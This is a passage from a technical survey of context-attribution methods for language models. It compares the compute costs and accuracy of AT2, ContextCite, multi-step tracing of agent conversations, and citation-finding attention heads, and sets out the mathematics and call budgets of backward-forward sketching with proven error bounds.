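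Training takes 2,000 × 32 = 64,000 forward passes, plus generating the 2,000 responses if they don't exist yet. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of a forward pass, even when the software has to recompute the attention weights. If a competing method takes m passes per response, AT2 uses less compute overall, including the 64,000 training passes, after about 64,000/(m − 0.5) responses.

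| Method that AT2 replaces | Passes per response | Responses until AT2 breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, 32 ablations | 32 | 2,030 |
| Regression, 64 ablations | 64 | 1,010 |
| Regression, 256 ablations | 256 | 250 |
| Exact LOO, 100 sources | 101 | 640 |
| Exact LOO, 1,000 sources | 1,001 | 64 |

Over 10,000 responses, AT2 costs about 7 passes per response, nearly all of it training. Over 100,000, it costs about one.

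The break-even point is different if we count tokens rather than passes. During training, AT2 blocks the model's attention to the removed text but leaves the text in place, so each pass is full length, whereas ContextCite's passes include only half the text. For texts of equal length, AT2 would need about 4,100 responses to break even with 32 ContextCite ablations. Someone who trains AT2 on the Dolly prompts, which were at most 10,000 characters long, and then scores much longer documents will break even sooner, because the passes saved in scoring are longer than the training passes.

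Training AT2 isn't worth the compute for a single investigation, such as tracing one suspicious answer. However, published coefficients are available for several open models, so users of those models only need to run the scoring step.

### Tracing long conversations

Reading influence from attention takes little compute, which matters most when one explanation requires many attributions. *Tokengeist* gives an example from an airline's customer service. In turn 28, an agent told a customer that travel insurance would provide a full refund. Average attention and similar one-step methods score the earlier turns by their direct influence on that sentence. The top score went to turn 27, which confirmed the cancellation but contained nothing about insurance. The claim rested on turn 24, where the agent had worked out that the customer was eligible. That conclusion drew on the customer's health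 reason in turn 23 and an insurance record the agent had looked up in turn 9.

Deletion has the same weakness, because deleting turn 23 changes little while turn 24 stays in the transcript.

Tokengeist therefore repeats the attribution at each step. It scores the earlier turns, picks at most three of the highest-scoring ones, and then scores the turns that came before each of those. It stops at anything a user or the system prompt supplied. When it reaches the result of a tool, such as a database lookup, it goes straight to the turn where the agent called that tool. It follows a chain for at most eight steps and afterwards discards links that score below 85% of the strongest link from the same turn.

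Tokengeist attributes each turn only once, so it never needs more attributions than there are turns, and conversations in the larger of its two test sets average 27 turns. Without that limit, following three turns at each of eight steps could take thousands of attributions. Twenty attributions would take 20 passes with attention and 1,280 with ContextCite, which needs 64 passes per attribution.

The tests covered 493 statements from ConFETTI and 3,099 from TauBench, two collections of conversations in which agents use tools. The table gives averages over four models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. Link F1 measures how well the links between turns match a reference graph, and source recall is the share of original sources that the method reached. The times are for ConFETTI, and those for ContextCite were measured on one of the four models.

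| | Link F1, ConFETTI | Link F1, TauBench | Source recall, ConFETTI | Source recall, TauBench | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention, one step | 38.4 | 18.8 | 33.7 | 15.4 | 0.2 |
| AT2, one step | 40.2 | 18.1 | 39.1 | 19.9 | 0.2 |
| ContextCite, one step | 38.1 | 17.1 | 39.1 | 24.0 | 9.5 |
| Average attention, traced | 70.3 | 52.5 | 91.9 | 86.9 | 0.6 |
| AT2, traced | 72.4 | 54.5 | 92.5 | 86.2 | 0.6 |
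| ContextCite, traced | 65.8 | 48.6 | 83.9 | 78.2 | 23.3 |

Tracing matters far more than the choice of scoring method. Average attention with tracing does much better than ContextCite without it, and takes about a sixteenth of the time. On TauBench, ContextCite took 70 seconds per statement with tracing and 817 in the worst case.

For the attention methods, the fixed rule that connects a tool's result to the call that produced it alone accounts for over half of the gain in link F1 on ConFETTI and about a third on TauBench. The rule barely improves source recall on TauBench, so the repeated attribution is what leads back to the original sources there.

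*Tokengeist* attributes ContextCite's weaker results partly to the number of sources. A ConFETTI conversation has a median of 77 sentences, more than the 64 ablations in each call. 64 ablations are often enough even for 100 sentences when only a few matter, but after the first step Tokengeist explains whole turns instead of short statements, and a whole turn may depend on many sentences. A larger budget would show whether this is the cause, but it would make ContextCite, already the slowest method, even slower.

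AT2's training helped less here than in the original AT2 tests. With tracing on TauBench, AT2 scored 62.8 against 55.0 for average attention on Qwen2.5-7B, but 40.3 against 52.5 on Llama-3.1-8B. AttnTrace, which had done well at finding planted passages, was the weakest of the attention methods, with a traced link F1 of 42.5 on ConFETTI and 20.8 on TauBench. ContextCite beat average attention on two of the four models on TauBench. These rankings are not reliable enough to choose a method for a new model without testing it.

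Language models generated the reference graphs, and people checked a sample and the cases where the models disagreed. A high score therefore means agreement with a plausible account of where the information came from. It doesn't show that deleting those turns would have changed the answer.

### Heads that find citations

Some recent work uses no ablations and instead looks for heads that attend to supporting evidence. In *Citation Failure in LLMs*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) compared three ways of weighting heads: a plain average, an average of 16 selected heads, and AT2. They selected the 16 heads that gave the most weight to relevant documents in 150 examples per dataset. This takes far fewer passes than AT2's 64,000, but it requires examples in which the relevant documents are already labelled.

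Each question came with about 20 documents. The first two columns below show the percentage of evidence documents that each method found when the model had answered correctly. The last two show the percentage of statements that an automatic checker judged to be supported by the two highest-scoring passages. These results use the same weights on questions about scientific papers and summaries of government reports, neither of which was used in training.

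| | Evidence found, Qwen3-8B | Evidence found, Llama-3.1-8B | New tasks, Qwen3-8B | New tasks, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all heads | 57.2 | 77.3 | 65.0 | 71.1 |
| 16 selected heads | 72.7 | 87.3 | 70.6 | 71.7 |
| AT2 | 80.7 | 82.1 | 72.2 | 71.6 |
| Citations the model wrote | 84.9 | 78.7 | 53.9 | 47.4 |
| Text retriever | 85.7 | 85.0 | 66.3 | 66.9 |

On the new tasks, choosing heads made almost no difference for Llama but a large difference for Qwen, especially on yes-or-no questions, where the answer shares no wording with the evidence. On those questions, the plain average found the right document 29% of the time, the selected heads 67% and AT2 96%. The retriever, which compares texts without using the model's internals, matched or beat AT2 on the original tasks. It had the advantage of using the question, while the attention methods used only attention from the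 answer.

*Reading Citations from Attention* goes further by using a single head. To choose it, the researchers had a model answer questions about 200 long documents and matched each clause of the answers to the source sentence closest in meaning. They favoured heads whose strongest attention most often fell within the matching sentence, and penalised heads that concentrated on one sentence when a clause had no good match.

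The method also has a rule for when to cite nothing. A ranking always has a top source, even if the model answered from memory, so the rule is based on how concentrated the attention is. The score is a sentence's share of the attention minus the entropy of all the shares, scaled to run from 0 (all on one sentence) to 1 (evenly spread). If the score is below −0.7, the method doesn't cite the sentence. With 100 sentences and perfectly even attention, each sentence scores 0.01 − 1 = −0.99, so the method cites nothing. If one sentence has half the attention and the other 99 share the rest equally, that sentence scores 0.50 − 0.65 = −0.15, and the method cites it.

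On LongBench-Cite, a test of citations in long documents, this gave an F1 of 82.7 to 86.4 on four models. GPT-4o judged whether the cited text supported each statement. LongCite-8B, a model trained to write citations, scored 72.0 with its own citations and 86.4 with those read from its attention. Adding more heads lowered F1 slightly, with Qwen2.5-7B falling from 82.7 for one head to 81.2 for ten.

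*RCStat* found that selecting heads by their raw attention scores gave more accurate attributions than selecting them by their attention weights, which are the scores rescaled to add up to 1.

These tests measure whether a sentence supports the answer, which is also how the heads were chosen. This criterion would favour a sentence that confirms an answer the model already knew, whereas AT2's training favours heads whose attention predicts the effect of deleting a source.

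### What a user gives up

All these methods require access to the model's internals, which rules out commercial services. Even with an open model, fast attention implementations such as FlashAttention never store the attention weights, so the software has to recompute them from saved intermediate results. AT2 also needs new coefficients for each model. *Tokengeist* tests only four models because those were the ones with published coefficients.

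An open model can read a transcript that another model wrote, as in the TauBench tests, where GPT-4.1 played the agent. The attention then shows how the open model connects the text, which may differ from what GPT-4.1 relied on. *Tokengeist* checked this by having two of the open models rewrite the agents' turns and then tracing each model's own text. Tracing still did much better than one-step attribution. However, the test could score only statements whose whole chain of sources survived the rewriting, so these results may come from easier cases.

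AT2's most serious drawback is that it never checks how deleting sources would change the particular answer it explains. Its coefficients reflect how attention was related, on average, to the effects of deletion in the training examples. Because the same coefficients apply to every response, AT2 can score a sentence highly when the model attends to it but would have given the same answer from memory. More computation doesn't correct this, whereas a ContextCite user can always run more ablations of the article in question.

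A few passes can make up for part of the loss. The one-pass check of deleting the top-ranked sources together works here too. A user could also keep only AT2's top ten sources and compute LOO scores among them, much as AttriBoT does after pruning with a small model. That takes 11 short passes, whether there were originally 100 sources or 1,000, but it can't recover a source that AT2 ranked too low to keep.

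## Estimates with a proven error bound (backward–forward sketching)

AttriBoT and AT2 take little computation, but neither has a proven error bound. In November 2026, Liaw and colleagues published an algorithm that has one and estimates the LOO scores of all n sources at once. The number of model calls it needs for an error of ε grows as √log(1/ε)/ε and does not depend on n. This bound assumes that the response's probability changes smoothly as sources fade out of the prompt, whereas ContextCite's k log n bound assumes that few sources matter. The constants in the proof are large, so for texts of ordinary length, deleting every source in turn still takes less computation.

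### Switching a source partly off

The algorithm uses derivatives, which describe the effect of very small changes, so it needs a way to delete a small part of a source. Each source i gets a number wᵢ between 0 and 1, where 0 keeps the source and 1 deletes it. This reverses the convention for ablation vectors, in which 1 means kept. Let φ(w) be the log-probability of the original response given w, the vector of these numbers. It is φ(0) with the full context and φ(eᵢ) with only source i deleted, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. Source i's LOO score is φ(0) − φ(eᵢ).

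Liaw and colleagues apply these settings inside the model's attention heads. The algorithm multiplies each head's attention weight on every token in source i by 1 − wᵢ, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. If aⱼ is the head's raw score for token j, uⱼ is the information it takes from that token, and wⱼ is the setting of the source that contains the token, the head's output becomes

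$$o(w) = \frac{\sum_j (1-w_j)\, e^{a_j}\, u_j}{\sum_j (1-w_j)\, e^{a_j}}.$$

Tokens outside the context, such as those of the question, always have a setting of 0. Suppose a head gives half of its attention to the sentence that states the bridge's opening year. Half deleting that sentence reduces its weight from 0.5 to 0.25 and the total from 1 to 0.75, so its new share is one third.

At wᵢ = 1, no head in any layer can attend to the source, so the model computes exactly what it would without the source, provided the other tokens keep their original positions. There is no standard way to delete part of a source, and Liaw and colleagues warn that some ways would violate the smoothness assumption their proof needs.

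### Why the gradient isn't enough

The same head shows what goes wrong if we use only the gradient. Let p be the share of attention that the head gives to a source in the full context. When a fraction w of the source is missing, its share is

$$\frac{p(1-w)}{1-pw} = p - (1-p)\left(pw + p^2w^2 + p^3w^3 + \dots\right).$$

This is a Taylor expansion, which writes a function as a sum of a constant, a term in w, a term in w², and so on. The gradient gives only the term in w. Using that term alone, we would estimate that deleting the whole source lowers the share by p(1 − p), but it actually lowers the share by p. With N terms after the constant, the expansion captures a fraction 1 − pᴺ of the fall.

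| Share of attention on the source | Captured by the gradient | Captured by four terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 94% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 34% |

The gradient is least accurate when a head depends most heavily on one source, because a head with 90% of its attention on a sentence keeps most of it there even after the sentence is half deleted. *AtP* (2024), which uses gradients to find the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour, reports that gradients miss many components for this reason.

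Other parts of the model add further curvature. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) studied gradient estimates of the effect of changing one internal component's value. Most of the error came from the rest of the network's response to the change, not from curvature at the component itself. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. If sources behave like components in this respect, a correction based only on the attention formula would miss most of the error.

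### The stability assumption

For n sources, the expansion also has terms for combinations:

$$\phi(w) = \phi(0) + \sum_i b_i w_i + \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, w_i w_j + \sum_{i,j,k} C_{ijk}\, w_i w_j w_k + \dots$$

With 100 sources there are 10,000 second-order coefficients and a million third-order ones. The LOO score of source i needs only one coefficient of each order, because every other setting is 0:

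$$\phi(e_i) = \phi(0) + b_i + A_{ii} + C_{iii} + \dots$$

The algorithm has to estimate these few coefficients without computing all the others. It can do so if the coefficients become small quickly, which is what the stability assumption requires. Let ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ be the size of all the coefficients of order r together, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. The function φ is α-stable if, for every positive number B and every order r from 1 upwards,

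$$\lVert T^{(r)} \rVert \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}.$$

The main theorem uses B = 4, so the limit on the coefficients falls by a factor of four with each order, and the constant α(4) sets the overall scale. If the algorithm stops after N orders, the omitted terms sum to at most α(4)/(3·4ᴺ), which is about 0.1% of α(4) when N = 4.

Stability also limits how strongly sources can interact in a long text. Going from 100 to 1,000 sources multiplies the number of pairs by about 100. For the sum of the squared pair coefficients to stay the same, the typical coefficient has to become ten times smaller. This resembles a sparsity assumption, but it allows many small interactions as long as the sum of their squares is small enough.

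The single attention head shows how demanding the condition is. If the response's log-probability followed the source's share of attention, the coefficient of order r would have size (1 − p)pʳ, which falls at least fourfold with each order only if p is at most 1/4. For a larger share, no finite α(4) exists. The theorem formally avoids this problem by replacing functions such as softmax with polynomial approximations, so that the whole model is a polynomial. But as the approximation to a head with a share above 1/4 improves, α(4) grows without limit. A model could still be stable in practice if no such head matters much to the response, but this has to be tested empirically.

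### The algorithm

In computer science, a sketch is a small random summary of a large object. Here, each sketch summarises the set of all coefficients along one random direction. The algorithm's three settings are the number of orders N, the number of directions m and the number of exact evaluations K.

1. Run the model forwards and backwards once on the full context. This gives φ(0) and the exact first-order coefficient of every source.
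2. Draw a random direction g, which has one complex number for each source. Compute how the gradient changes as the settings move away from 0 along g, up to order N − 1. Repeat this for m directions.
3. For each source and each order from 2 to N, turn every direction's result into an estimate of the coefficient. Average the estimates after dropping the largest and smallest few.
4. Use the same results to estimate how noisy each source's score is. Delete the K sources with the noisiest scores one at a time, and replace their estimates with the exact values.

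If m + K is at least n, the algorithm skips all this and computes every LOO score exactly.

Step 2 gets all the orders from one call. It sets w to zg, where z is a symbol without a value, so every number in the model becomes a polynomial in z. Powers above z^(N−1) are dropped. This is called forward differentiation, and running it on the gradient computation, which is backpropagation, gives the method its name. Let cᵢᵣ(g) be the coefficient of z^(r−1) in the gradient for source i, divided by r. The estimate of the source's coefficient of order r is the real part of

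$$\frac{c_{ir}(g)\;\bar g_i^{\,r-1}}{(r-1)!},$$

where the bar denotes the complex conjugate, which reverses the angle of a complex number.

The random angles remove the unwanted coefficients. At order 3, cᵢᵣ(g) is a sum of terms such as Cᵢⱼₖgⱼgₖ. Multiplying twice by the conjugate of gᵢ cancels the angles only when j and k both equal i. Every other term still has a random angle and averages to zero. If g were real, gⱼ² would always be positive, so terms with j = k ≠ i would not average to zero and the estimate for source i would include interactions with source j.

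Step 3 uses a trimmed mean because products of several random numbers are occasionally very large, and one extreme value could badly distort an ordinary average. In the proof, the number of values dropped grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required.

The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the n estimates is within ε·α(4) of the exact value. The number of calls is at most a constant times

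$$\min\left\{n,\ \frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)} + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right\}.$$

Halving the error therefore takes slightly more than twice as many calls, compared with four times as many for plain sampling or for a regression under the bound in the ContextCite section.

### The quadratic case

The method is easiest to follow when φ has only second-order terms, so that φ(w) = φ(0) + wᵀAw. Deleting source i alone then changes the log-probability by Aᵢᵢ, an entry on the diagonal of the matrix A. Take three sources with

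$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Deleting source 1 lowers the log-probability by 2, deleting source 2 lowers it by 1, and source 3 is irrelevant. Deleting sources 1 and 2 together lowers it by 2 instead of 3, which can happen when an answer needs both sources.

One call with a direction g returns the product Ag. For a quadratic function, random signs work as well as complex numbers, so the directions here contain only 1 and −1. Multiplying each entry of Ag by the matching entry of g gives an estimate of the diagonal:

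| Direction g | Ag | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1) | (−1.5, −0.5, 0) | (−1.5, −0.5, 0) |
| (1, −1, 1) | (−2.5, 1.5, 0) | (−2.5, −1.5, 0) |
| Average | | (−2, −1, 0) |

The average is exact here because the errors happen to cancel. Each estimate for source 1 is off by 0.5, the size of its interaction with source 2. The estimate for source 3 has no error in either direction because source 3 doesn't interact with any other source.

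Statisticians call this Hutchinson's diagonal estimator. *A Tight Analysis of Hutchinson's Diagonal Estimator* (Dharangutte and Musco, 2022) shows that the total squared error across all n entries is, on average, the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries divided by m, which is 0.5/m in the example. Adding a thousand sources that don't interact with any others would leave this total unchanged, so the number of directions need not grow with n.

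Zhang and Wang correct their gradient estimates with the same kind of product, which takes about three times as much computation as a backward pass. They choose the direction to match the one component they want, so there is no sampling error. For sources, using eᵢ as the direction would give Aᵢᵢ exactly but require a separate call for each source. Each call with a random direction gives an estimate for every source.

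### Why sketching the gradient takes fewer calls

The stability assumption and the use of random complex directions come from research on training data. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) presents a method for predicting how a model would behave if some examples had been left out of its training. The method gives each training example a setting between 0 and 1 and treats the whole training run as a function of these settings. It repeats the training along random directions, stores the results, and uses them to predict the effect of leaving out any small set of examples.

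Gunn sketches the function itself rather than its gradient. Adapted to leave-one-out (LOO) scores, this method takes about log(n)/ε² calls for n sources and an error of ε. If we leave out constants and smaller factors, an error of 0.01 for 1,000 sources would take about 69,000 calls, compared with 215 for backward–forward sketching.

In the quadratic example, a call without the gradient returns one number, gᵀAg, which mixes all the entries of A. The estimate for source i is half of this number times the square of gᵢ's conjugate. For source 3, whose true effect is 0, the estimate from one direction has a standard deviation of about 1.7, because it picks up noise from the effects of sources 1 and 2. With the gradient, the error in source 3's estimate is always 0, because each source's estimate contains noise only from coefficients that involve that source.

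As a result, only a few sources can have very noisy estimates. Let sᵢ be the method's upper limit on the standard error for source i from a single direction. If α(4) = 1, the squares of all the sᵢ sum to at most 1/16, so at most 25 sources can have an sᵢ above 0.05. If the algorithm evaluates those 25 exactly, 25 directions reduce the standard error of every other source to at most 0.05/√25 = 0.01. This takes 50 calls, leaving aside the proof's safety margins. Without exact evaluations, one source could have an sᵢ of 1/4, and reaching 0.01 would take 625 directions. Exact evaluations would not help Gunn's sketch in the same way, because every source's estimate can be noisy at once.

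The log n factor disappears for a similar reason. When all n estimates are noisy, the number of directions has to grow with log n to prevent a large error in any of them. In backward–forward sketching, the estimates for most sources have so little noise that their chances of a large error add up to a small total, however many sources there are.

Backpropagation needs a single output to start from. In context attribution, that output is the probability of a response that already exists. In Gunn's setting, the training runs take place before anyone has chosen which output to explain, so this shortcut isn't available. Gunn's bound has the advantage of covering the deletion of several items together, while Liaw and colleagues prove theirs only for single deletions. For the three bridge sentences that each give the opening year, Liaw and colleagues' bound guarantees scores close to the LOO scores,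 which are near zero.

### A lower bound on the number of calls

Liaw and colleagues also proved that, in general, no algorithm with the same kind of access can reduce the number of calls by more than a constant factor. The proof uses quadratic functions, each defined by a matrix A. For these functions, each call gives at most two products of A with a vector, and finding all the LOO scores is the same as finding the diagonal of A.

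Suppose that A is a d × d matrix of random numbers. The products show how A acts on the vectors an algorithm has tried, but the rest of A stays as unpredictable as before. After d/8 products, at least half of the diagonal entries still contain independent random parts. In the proof, each of these parts has a standard deviation of 1/(64d). The largest of these errors is typically about √(log d) times bigger than a single one, so some estimate will be wrong by an amount of order √(log d)/d. An error of at most ε therefore takes a number of products of order √(log(1/ε))/ε, even if the algorithm chooses each vector in response to earlier results.

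The argument adapts one from *Fixed-sparsity matrix approximation from matrix-vector products* (Amsel, Halikias and colleagues, 2024), which measures the total error over all entries and proves that it can't fall faster than 1/√m in general, where m is the number of products. Liaw and colleagues instead measure the largest error in any single entry. That error can fall almost as fast as 1/m, because an algorithm can find the few noisy entries and compute them exactly.

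As ε shrinks, the two bounds grow at the same rate, but their constants differ greatly. The proven lower bound is √log(1/ε)/(14,189·ε) calls. At ε = 0.01 this is 0.015 calls, and it exceeds one call only when ε is below about 0.0002. The lower bound is therefore informative only at very high accuracy and isn't useful for the budgets in earlier sections.

The lower bound also applies only to algorithms that treat the model as a black box, which returns values and derivatives for chosen settings. An algorithm that examines the model's computation directly, or one that assumes more than stability, might need fewer calls. The proof uses random matrices in which every source interacts with every other, while ContextCite and SPEX assume the opposite. If only a few sources matter, the bound does not rule out a sparse method that finds them with fewer calls. It also does not limit savings within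 each call, such as those from AttriBoT's caching.

### A test with twelve chunks

Liaw and colleagues tested the algorithm on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a prompt of 12 short invented news items, each treated as one source. The question was what colour a ceramic coating turns when heated. Only the seventh item mentioned the coating, and the model correctly answered blue.

The researchers first ranked the items by gradient size. The seventh item had the largest gradient, so they evaluated it exactly and kept it in the prompt while they sketched the other 11. They ran 128 trials with eight directions each, and in each trial they dropped the largest and smallest of the eight estimates before averaging the rest.

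With the same number of directions, backward–forward sketches varied less between trials than sketches without the gradient. For the four items and three numbers of orders shown, the algorithm's estimate of its own noise stayed above the actual standard deviation and rose with it as more of an item was deleted. If the same holds for other prompts, a user could rely on this estimate to choose which sources to evaluate exactly.

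The test also estimated the size of the coefficients, which became smaller at each of the four orders measured. This is weak evidence for the stability assumption, since four orders are too few to tell whether the decline continues. The measurement also left out changes to the seventh item, the only one that mattered to the answer. Large higher-order coefficients would be most likely for that item, because heads that copy the answer probably give it much of their attention.

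Gunn measured many more orders, but for changes to the training data of microgpt, a tiny language model trained on a list of names. Over 100 orders, the coefficients shrank faster than exponentially. Gunn then predicted what the model's loss on the name "max" would be if training had left out the 18 names that contain an x. With 500 random directions, predictions that used second- and third-order terms were more accurate than linear ones. These results show that a real learning algorithm can be stable, but they don't show whether attention masks in a large model are stable too.

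Liaw and colleagues call their experiment a proof of concept and note that for 12 sources it may be faster to compute all the LOO scores directly. The experiment needed ten calls for the eight directions, one exact evaluation and the initial gradient, and most of these take much longer than a scoring pass. It also used gradients to choose which source to evaluate exactly, whereas the algorithm uses estimated noise. This would matter for a source with a small gradient and large higher-order terms, but this prompt had none.

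### How many calls the guarantee takes

The theorem gives only a growth rate, but its proof uses specific values. The number of orders N is the base-4 logarithm of 1/ε, or about 3.3 for ε = 0.01. The other two settings work out to

$$K = \frac{16\sqrt{N}}{\varepsilon} \quad\text{and}\quad m = 16K\left(1 + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}\right).$$

The table uses these formulas with δ = 0.01, meaning a 1% chance that some estimate exceeds the limit. The figures are calculated from the proof, not measured. The first row has the largest ε that the proof allows.

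| ε | Directions (m) | Exact evaluations (K) | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 19,100 | 360 | 19,500 |
| 0.01 | 111,300 | 2,900 | 114,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.10 million | 35,700 | 1.14 million |

At ε = 0.01, meeting the guarantee takes fewer calls than exact LOO only if there are more than about 114,000 sources. If each source is a 30-token sentence, the text is about 3.4 million tokens long. If each source is a single token, as in the theorem, the text is about 114,000 tokens long, which many models can read.

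But each sketching call takes more computation than a scoring pass. With naive methods, the computation grows exponentially with the number of derivative orders, N. With Taylor mode, the method used here, it grows only as N² or N log N, according to *Learning Differential Equations that are Easy to Solve* (2020). For four orders, each ordinary number in the model needs three extra complex numbers. Multiplying a complex number by the model's weights takes twice the computation of multiplying a real one, and computing the gradient roughly doubles the total. A call therefore takes at least about 12 times the computation of a scoring pass. On this rough count, the break-even point for ε = 0.01 rises from 114,000 sources to about 1.3 million.

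Software may add to this. Dangel, Zeinhofer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Taylor Mode Automatic Differentiation*, found that Taylor mode in JAX, the library Liaw and colleagues used, was 50% slower than repeated backpropagation at computing a sum of second derivatives for a small network. Dangel and colleagues' faster version would not help here, because it adds up the results for different directions inside the network, and a trimmed mean needs each direction's result separately. Liaw and colleagues also ran the model at 64-bit precision, which is much slower than the 16-bit precision common for language models.

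The guaranteed error bound also scales with α(4), which nobody has measured for a large model. If one source has a second-order coefficient of 5, stability requires α(4) to be at least 16 × 5 = 80. With α(4) = 80 and ε = 0.01, the permitted error is 0.8, enough to change the response's probability by a factor of 2.2. Evaluating such a source exactly beforehand, as the experiment did with the seventh item, removes it from the calculation, but a user would need to know which sources to treat this way. If α(4) grows with the length of the text, the number of calls needed for a fixed absolute error grows too, even though n does not appear in the formula.

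The proof's constants are probably much larger than necessary, and the algorithm can run with fewer directions if the user gives up the guarantee. For 1,000 sources, 20 directions and 50 exact evaluations would take about as much computation as 290 scoring passes, less than a third of what exact LOO takes. AttriBoT's grouping saves more at that length but doesn't provide an error estimate for each source. No published test compares the two methods or runs backward–forward sketching on a text with hundreds of sources.
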